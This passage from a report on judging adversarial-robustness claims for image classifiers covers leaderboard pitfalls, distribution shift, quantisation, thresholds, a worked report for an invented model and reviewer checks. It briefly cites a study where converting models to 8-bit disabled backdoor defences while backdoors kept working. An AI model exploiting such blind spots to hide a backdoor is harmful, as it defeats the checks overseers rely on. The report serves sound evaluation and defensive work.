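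The second comparison is better for judging a defence, because it leaves out most of the effect of choosing a different network. It is still approximate, because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture of about half of the models and used one for a related architecture. He also names a MeanSparse model as the most robust, at 75.28%, which is its AutoAttack figure and not its best known robust accuracy. Anyone who quotes RobustBench should say which column the figure comes from.

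When every model is tested with the same budget, the budget's flaws affect every result. Croce and colleagues intend the budgets to be small enough to leave the correct label unchanged, but for CIFAR-10 a budget of 8/255 is often too large for this. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 review the 2,629 altered images that their best model misclassified. The reviewers judged 727 of these invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

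The reviewers were few and not independent, so the number of invalid images is uncertain. The corrected figure also cannot go into the leaderboard beside uncorrected ones, because each model has its own set of altered images. A fair correction would require people to check the images for every model in the comparison.

RobustBench also ranks models only by upper estimates of their robust accuracy. One model in the CIFAR-10 table has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. Its robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.4 percentage points, but it ranks 92nd. Someone who needs a guarantee would have to skip dozens of models that have higher accuracy under attack but no certified accuracy.

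### Other attacks and shifted data

A model's rank in one table is a weak guide to how well it resists attacks it was not trained against. *Auto-ART* tested ten RobustBench models against attacks under several distance measures and counted an image as robust only if the model withstood all of them. Accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower than under a single distance measure, and the drop had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the models. Several of the ten are less than three points apart under L∞ changes, so variation of this size could change their order. The result needs confirmation because the paper presents the ten models as the top of the leaderboard in March 2026, but they include models ranked 18th and 19th a month later.

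A design choice can affect robustness to some attacks more than others. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, changed the first layers of several networks and trained them against L∞ attacks. Robustness to L∞ attacks improved, and robustness to L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training, improved more. Two models with similar L∞ results may therefore differ considerably under another distance.

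Models can rank differently under attack than on images altered by natural effects such as fog. Croce and colleagues give results for three models trained against L∞ changes. Their accuracies under AutoAttack are 59.53%, 53.42% and 49.25%, compared with 0% for an undefended model. On 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog, the undefended model scored highest, at 74.4%. The other three scored 31.1%, 22.0% and 38.8%, so the least robust of them under attack did best of the three in fog.

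Fog is an extreme case. Averaged over all corruptions of CIFAR-10, the leading L∞ model of 2021 scored 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for the undefended model. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, however, a model trained against L∞ changes scored 36.09%, while an undefended network with a similar design scored 39.48%. An average over corruptions therefore cannot replace testing under the particular conditions in which a system will work.

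Rankings hold up better when the new images resemble the old ones. Croce and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 models on other collections with the same ten classes and found a clear positive correlation between robust accuracy on those collections and on the original images. Part of this correlation may exist because some models are better overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) corrects for this when data changes without an attacker. It estimates the accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy reach on the new images, and counts only the tested model's accuracy above that estimate as additional robustness.

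Visual similarity is a poor predictor of how much robustness carries over to new images. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained models on images from several sources and tested them on a source they had not seen. Both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy partly carried over, but the amount correlated poorly with a standard measure of similarity between sources. A supplier who argues that a customer's images look like the test images has therefore not shown that the robustness figure applies to them.

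Comparisons between models also depend on the severity of the shift. According to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), one model's lead over another may disappear under a slightly stronger shift of the same type. A comparison at a single level of fog or noise has the same weakness as a comparison at a single perturbation budget.

### Physical attacks and lower numerical precision

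Physical tests can reverse a digital ranking. In the ballot study by Kamal and colleagues, two networks had 0% accuracy under the digital L∞ attack but 100% after printing and scanning, so any network that beat them in the digital test could at best match them in the physical one. Wang and colleagues tested production cars and found attack success rates far below those in earlier papers. Both studies suggest that digital figures can help choose candidates for a physical test but should not replace it.

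The model a customer receives may also differ from the one tested. Developers often convert a network's numbers from 32-bit to 8-bit or smaller values (quantisation) so that it runs faster on a phone or sensor. The extra rounding changes the answers slightly and can mask gradients, so a converted model may appear more robust without being so.

*AERIAL* (2026) compared full-precision and 8-bit versions of networks that classify brain signals. For one network, EEGNet, accuracy under attack was 22.83% at full precision, 22.57% for an 8-bit version converted after training and 22.52% for one trained with the rounding included. To check for gradient masking, the researchers also tested the two 8-bit versions on adversarial examples made on the full-precision network. Accuracy was 22.78% and 22.70% respectively. If rounding had hidden the 8-bit versions' weaknesses from the direct attack, the transferred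 examples should have lowered accuracy clearly more than that attack did.

These 8-bit networks were simulated on an ordinary computer, so the researchers compared one with a version on a small device made to run such networks. Accuracy under attack was 27.58% in simulation and 27.78% on the device, and the two versions gave the same answer for about 98% of the altered inputs. For this network, testing the simulation before conversion gives a good estimate of accuracy under attack on the device.

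Other studies found larger effects. *GenoArmory* (2025) attacked models that analyse DNA sequences and found that quantisation reduced the attack success rate considerably for DNABERT-2 but hardly at all for NT1. Quantisation could therefore change which of the two ranks as more robust. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 8-bit networks resisted some attacks better than the full-precision originals. But that study used existing attacks without adapting them to the device, so the advantage might disappear under adapted attacks.

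The effect of lower precision also depends on the attack. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), low-precision versions of an ImageNet classifier resisted small changes spread over the whole picture better than the original did, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the changes grew. Conspicuous patches made using the 32-bit model remained highly effective against the 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit versions. A supplier could therefore report a real improvement against faint changes for a camera that attackers are more likely to target with stickers.

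Defences against poisoning may be even more sensitive to conversion. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that conversion to 8-bit values made every backdoor defence it tested ineffective, while the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. This is a good reason to test the converted model with its defence in place, although it does not show that defences against evasion fail in the same way.

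Evaluators can check a converted model with little work by running the adversarial examples from the original test on it and then attacking it directly. If accuracy under either attack is clearly lower than the original figure, that figure does not apply to the converted model. If both accuracies are about the same as the original figure, as in *AERIAL*, a reader has some reason to trust that figure for that network and that attack.

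### Fixed tests or tests for each use

RobustBench reflects one view of standardisation, that everyone should run the same test so that results are comparable. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* makes a similar case for AI testing in general. Reporting from an international summit, it says that laboratories' safety tests are rarely compatible and that standards bodies use only partly overlapping vocabularies, which makes results hard to compare across borders. Participants wanted a test in Nairobi to carry the same weight in New York. Their proposals include a shared glossary, technical reports that map existing testing standards, and standards for reproducibility.

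The opposing view is that a test should match the system's use, because comparable figures are of little value if they measure robustness to the wrong attacker. The results for fog, printed ballots and patches support this view. Even Croce and colleagues write that a good RobustBench result does not guarantee safety in deployment, since small pixel changes may not represent all realistic threats. ISO's draft is closer to this view because it lets the provider choose both the test conditions and the threshold.

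If each provider sets its own threshold, pass and fail results don't show which model is better, because a better model can fail a strict threshold while a worse one passes a lenient one. Suppose one provider uses the leading CIFAR-10 model and allows an accuracy drop of less than 15 points, while another uses the 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues and allows less than 45. At 8/255, the leading model fails because its accuracy drops 20.0 points, from 93.68% to 73.71%, while the older model passes with a drop of 43.1 points, from 87.14% to 44.04%.

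Such thresholds can reasonably differ between systems with different uses if a pass is only meant to show that a system suits its own use. An app that sorts holiday photographs can tolerate more errors than one that sorts medical scans, so their verdicts need not be comparable. Verdicts do need to be comparable when two products compete for the same use, because a buyer will read "pass" as the same achievement for both. A sector body could ensure this by setting one threshold, with one budget and one attack, for everyone who sells products for that use.

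Providers could also combine a common reference test with a test for the particular use. All makers of traffic-sign readers might attack their classifiers on the same public set of sign photographs, using AutoAttack with the same budget. Each maker would then test its whole system with stickers, cameras and moving cars. Suppose reader E has a robust accuracy of 60% in the reference test and misses 10% of stickered signs in the road test, while reader F has a robust accuracy of 50% and misses 4%. If the road tests were equally demanding, a car maker should choose F, because the road tests resemble the attack it expects.

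The reference result would still help to judge the laboratory as well as the product. RobustBench provides the weights of many models whose results are well established. On the model by Mądry and colleagues, the two strongest attacks known in 2021 gave accuracies only 0.03 points apart. If a laboratory measures 50% on this model, where AutoAttack gives 44.04%, it has missed adversarial examples for at least 5.96% of the test inputs, and its figures for other models are suspect too. Croce and colleagues warn that attacks may have become specialised to such familiar models, so the laboratory should check its results on several of them.

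A common test is also cheap enough to repeat. ITU's report points out that developers now update models weekly, so a yearly certificate soon describes an old version. A provider could run a digital reference test after each update, and repeat the expensive road test when the result changes noticeably or the provider replaces the camera or the defence. The risk is that an update could weaken the system against stickers without affecting the reference result.

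The combination has other weaknesses. Developers would tune their models to a public test, and the results for MeanSparse suggest this can happen even without intent. The organisers would therefore have to accept lower figures from new attacks and correct old results. They could keep the test images secret instead, but then outsiders could no longer check the figures. Systems with random defences would need different rules or have to go without a reference result, as they do on RobustBench.

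Two authorities could agree on a test and accept the same measured accuracies from one laboratory, but apply different minimums. ITU's report mentions joint tests of language models by Japan and the UK as an example of how countries' different risk thresholds can affect joint testing. For each authority to apply its own minimum, the provider has to publish the measured figures and test conditions, not just a "pass".

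## Filling in and judging a robustness report

A robustness profile lists what a reader needs to interpret a robustness figure and repeat the test. There seems to be no official form for one. The table below combines items from the law, two draft standards and research practice, and no authority has approved the combination.

### A completed profile for model A

Suppose an online shop uses model A, the invented classifier from the earlier calculations, to sort photographs that customers upload when they return goods. A customer could alter the file before uploading it, so small changes to pixel values are a realistic attack.

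In the right-hand column, "law" means the AI Act's documentation duties for high-risk systems, which would probably not cover this shop. "Draft" means either ISO's draft on statistical methods or prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity. The classification for prEN 18282 is based on clause headings such as "Life cycle triggers". "Research" means published advice on evaluations and model cards, which are short documents that developers release with a model.

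| Item | Model A | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1: upload service that resizes photographs, colour-reduction step, classifier | Law, research |
| Intended use | Sorting returned goods into ten product types; a wrong type can cause a wrong refund | Law, research |
| Test data | 1,000 customer photographs from January 2026, 100 of each type, none used in training | Law, draft, research |
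| Attacker | A customer who wants any wrong label, knows the whole system and has unlimited attempts | Draft, research |
| Budget | L∞ change of up to 8/255 to the uploaded file; staff usually notice larger changes | Draft, research |
| Attacks | 1: Auto-PGD, DLR loss, 100 steps, five random starts, with BPDA for the colour reduction. 2: Square Attack, 5,000 queries. Code versions on file | Draft, research |
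| Clean accuracy | 940 of 1,000 = 94.0% (95% interval 92.5–95.5%) | Law, draft, research |
| Accuracy under attack | 510 of 1,000 = 51.0% (47.9–54.1%), worst case for each image; 56.0% under attack 1 and 58.0% under attack 2 | Law, research |
| Accuracy drop | 43.0 points (39.9–46.1) | Draft |
| Defence | Adversarial training (seven-step PGD, 8/255) and reduction to 32 colour levels. Cost: 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 2 milliseconds per photograph. Without the colour reduction: 49.0% under attack | Law, draft, research |
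| Certified accuracy | None; nobody attempted a proof | Research |
| Threshold | Clean accuracy of at least 90%, as in manual sorting. Under attack, the whole interval must lie above 45%, because staff can correct 110 errors among the 200 altered photographs expected each month. Set on 2 February 2026 | Draft |
| Known failures | Only 12 of 100 shoes correct under attack; attack 2 breaks 50 photographs that attack 1 misses; photographs of printed pictures not tested | Law, research |
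| Re-testing | After any change to the weights, image processing, hardware or product range; after a new attack on either defence; otherwise every six months | Draft |
| Tester | The developer's own team, 9–20 March 2026; signed report | Law |

Neither the Act nor ISO's draft calls for worst-case counting or an attack adapted to the defence. A supplier could omit both without breaking a rule, although they largely determine what the 51.0% means. The minimum accuracy of 45% under attack can be written as a failure rate below 55%, the form ISO uses in its rule for targeted assessments.

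### Checks in order of cost

The checks below start with the quickest. A reviewer can see at a glance that a budget is missing, but testing the surrounding system may take weeks.

| Possible fault | Question for the supplier | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing budget | How far could the attacker change an input? | A limit with its distance and scale, and results at several budgets |
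| Weak attack only | Which attacks did you run, with how many steps and starts? | The settings, a longer run with the same result, and an attack of a different kind |
| No adaptive attack on the defence | How did you change the attack to suit this defence? | Attack code that runs the complete defence and also breaks the undefended model |
| Average instead of worst case | Did an image count as correct only if it survived every attack? | The result for each image under each attack |
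| Threshold chosen after the result | When did you fix the threshold? | A dated document that someone outside the team received before the first attack |
| Model tested without the surrounding system | What happens to an input before and after it reaches the model? | Results for altered inputs sent through the installed system |

One short sentence can contain several of these faults:

> 94% accurate, robust to FGSM.

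The sentence gives no budget, test set or accuracy under attack, so a supplier could write it about a model whose accuracy fell from 94% to 60%. FGSM is also too weak to be the only attack, and Carlini and colleagues note that its inventors never intended it as a strong test. A corrected version would be:

> Version 2.1 labels 94.0% of 1,000 customer photographs correctly (95% interval 92.5–95.5%). If an attacker who knows the system changes each colour value by up to 8/255, Version 2.1 labels at most 51.0% of them correctly (sampling interval 47.9–54.1%). A photograph counts as correct under attack only if Version 2.1 labels it correctly under both Auto-PGD, adapted to the colour reduction, and Square Attack.

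The reviewer can sometimes tell from the figures alone that a reported accuracy is an average. Worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy under any single attack, so if model A's supplier reported 57.0% next to a result of 56.0% for attack 1, the 57.0% could not be the worst case.

The profile gives a reason to doubt the adaptive attack. Attack 2 uses no gradients, yet it breaks 50 photographs that attack 1 misses, which can be a sign of gradient masking. The evidence is not strong, because attack 1 does slightly better overall, but the colour reduction may still be hiding useful gradients. The reviewer should ask for another version of attack 1 with a different substitute for the colour-reduction step. If the new version broke 30 more photographs, accuracy under attack would fall to 48.0%, the lower end of the interval would drop below 45%, and model A would fail its threshold. The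 two points that the colour reduction seems to add could also disappear.

To document the surrounding system, Carlini and colleagues recommend supplying a one-line script that runs the full defence on any input. A reviewer can use it to check that the tested system matches the installed one. Govindarajulu and Dash (2024), in *AIShield Information for NIST*, also want evaluations to cover a system's interfaces and the setting in which it runs. They work for a company that sells such tests, but the advice is sound. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most system cards describe only the model and omit controls such as user authentication, logging and rate limits.

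These controls can change the result a lot. If the shop allows each account 20 uploads a day, the 5,000 queries that attack 2 makes for a single photograph would take one account 250 days. The limit would not stop a customer who had a copy of the model and could run the attack at home. The supplier should therefore report the result under the upload limit separately and keep the 51.0% as the worst case.

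Passing all six checks does not prove that a figure is right. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their much longer checklist, and that some of the strongest defences do not satisfy them all. If a reviewer finds a fault, the evidence is insufficient, but the model may still be robust.

### When a figure expires

If the developer retrains model A, the 51.0% is still true of version 2.1 but no longer describes the model that the shop uses. A newly published attack, by contrast, can show that the figure was too high from the start. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence with a claimed accuracy of 99% that later work reduces to 80%. Anyone who cites the defence afterwards should give 80%, because "the original result is wrong."

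ISO's draft has rules for changes to the model and its data. If a network continues to learn while in use, evaluators must test each update on both the new and the earlier data and keep the results. Testing on both would show whether the network had become less robust on familiar inputs while adapting to new ones. At a formal re-evaluation, they must repeat the original validation and document how the network and its conditions of use have changed. If the network moves to different hardware, evaluators must account for changes in arithmetic, including the order of calculations. The draft also recommends a final test when a network is retired, to help the designers of its successor.

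The draft's life-cycle clauses do not mention new attacks, so a supplier could follow them and keep publishing a figure that researchers have disproved. The supplier has to watch for attacks on similar defences and try them on its own product, because researchers may not test that particular product. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Keeping up with new attacks takes fairly little work if the test images, code and earlier results are still available.

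Monitoring a system in use cannot replace these tests. Govindarajulu and Dash describe a test before deployment as a "point-in-time analysis" and recommend continuous monitoring afterwards, with alerts when performance or incoming data moves outside set limits. The shop could learn from such alerts that customers had started sending a new kind of photograph. But an altered photograph that received the wrong label will be recorded as an ordinary return unless someone notices the error.

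Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found that major model updates rarely led to new documentation and that version numbers were inconsistent or missing. *Blueprints of Trust* proposes "living" system cards that record updates and repaired weaknesses across releases, like a software change log. A supplier should at least print the version and test date beside a robustness percentage, so that a buyer can see whether it applies to the product on offer.

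### How much detail to publish

In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) proposes that model cards state which protections a developer has applied and how many queries a user may make in a given time. Buyers need this information, but an attacker who knows the query limit can stay just below it. Appel acknowledges that published details may help attackers create adversarial examples, especially for models that anyone can download.

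The main argument for openness is that outsiders can find mistakes only in tests they can examine. Carlini and colleagues consider releasing source code and trained models one of the most useful ways to ensure that an evaluation is eventually correct. They report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences from ICLR 2018 as evaluating them. Researchers can also share code without publishing it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defences, notes that the code for each was available publicly or on request.

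Whether publication does harm depends partly on what the test assumed. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model assumes, at a minimum, that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training method and can query it. If the supplier tested model A against such an attacker, publishing these details does not make the 51.0% too optimistic. It may still help real attackers come closer to that worst case, as knowing the method helped those attacking the language-model defence MELON.

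A supplier can reduce this conflict by preparing three versions of the report:

| Version | Readers | Contents for model A |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Everyone | The corrected statement above, the tester, the test date, the main weaknesses and the conditions for re-testing |
| Full | Buyers and assessors | The complete profile, accuracy at other budgets, and results for each image |
| Confidential | An auditor or second laboratory, under a confidentiality agreement | Weights, attack code, altered photographs and instructions for exploiting weaknesses not yet repaired |

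The accuracy under attack must be the same in all three versions of the report. A supplier may have good reason to hide how an attack works, but leaving the attack's result out of the public figure makes the product look more robust than it is. The summary should list the other versions and who may see them. Once the supplier has repaired a weakness and customers have installed the update, it can move most of the details into the full version.

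When testing is confidential, readers have to trust the auditor, and an auditor chosen and paid by the supplier may be reluctant to report bad results. Publishing the auditor's name and the scope of the work helps a little, but it doesn't replace letting researchers with no ties to the supplier try to break the system.

### Reporting templates and how developers use them

The model card is the best-known template. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 with nine sections, including intended use, metrics, test data and caveats. Appel points out that none deals specifically with security and proposes a tenth, covering the risk of attack, the data, protections for the model, measures against theft, and security testing. In the part on testing, developers would state whether tests such as penetration tests took place and what they found. They would not have to give a perturbation budget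 or attack settings, so a developer could complete it with "tested against FGSM, no problems found".

Audit catalogues go further because they list what an assessor should examine. The *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), suggests methods and tools for testing systems and reviewing documents, and describes how to apply the criteria. It has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security and robustness, according to the consultancy d-fine's page about it. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* covers such services from development to operation.

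Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog* lists established indicators for quantifying targets where possible and gives guidance on documenting protective measures. VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* is closer to a form, with separate tables for topics such as data, fairness and robustness. A supplier could use either document to organise its evidence and add the robustness profile where the document covers attacks.

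Studies of model cards suggest that a template alone will not produce this evidence. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, using data from October 2022. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of cards, but the limitations section in only 17.4% and the evaluation section in 15.4%. Only 26.9% of the completed evaluation sections discussed results. If these rates are right, about 4% of all cards had an evaluation section that discussed results of any kind, and the share that discussed results under attack can be no higher.

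More recent figures look better, but they cover only popular models, and the analysis of safety content relied on keywords. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on the site in January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had content specifically about safety. The safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without a test procedure or the conditions under which its protections fail.

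The evidence on whether popular models are better documented is mixed. Liang and colleagues found evaluation sections in 47.0% of the 100 most downloaded models' cards, about three times the overall rate. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found no significant difference between more and less popular models on Hugging Face, and Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship within their top 500. The studies compared different groups, so popular models may have better cards than average even if the most popular of them don't have better cards than other popular models. A buyer cannot treat a high number of downloads as a sign that someone has documented a model's robustness.

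Even a completed checklist may leave its questions unanswered. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), a paper on adversarial training, includes a later response to Carlini and colleagues' checklist. Under "State a precise threat model", the response mainly lists features the defence lacks, such as a detector, and gives neither a budget nor the attacker's goal. The entry for clean accuracy is only "We reported." The entry on the variety of attacks is more useful because it names several kinds, including a random search and an attack designed for this model.

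Automatic scoring could show which entries are missing. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to judge whether public documents covered each topic in detail, mentioned it or left it out, and scored 50 models for less than $3. Such a score measures how much a developer wrote, not whether the tests were sound. Adversarial robustness counts for only 2 of the 100 points in their score, so a developer could publish nothing about it and still score 98%.
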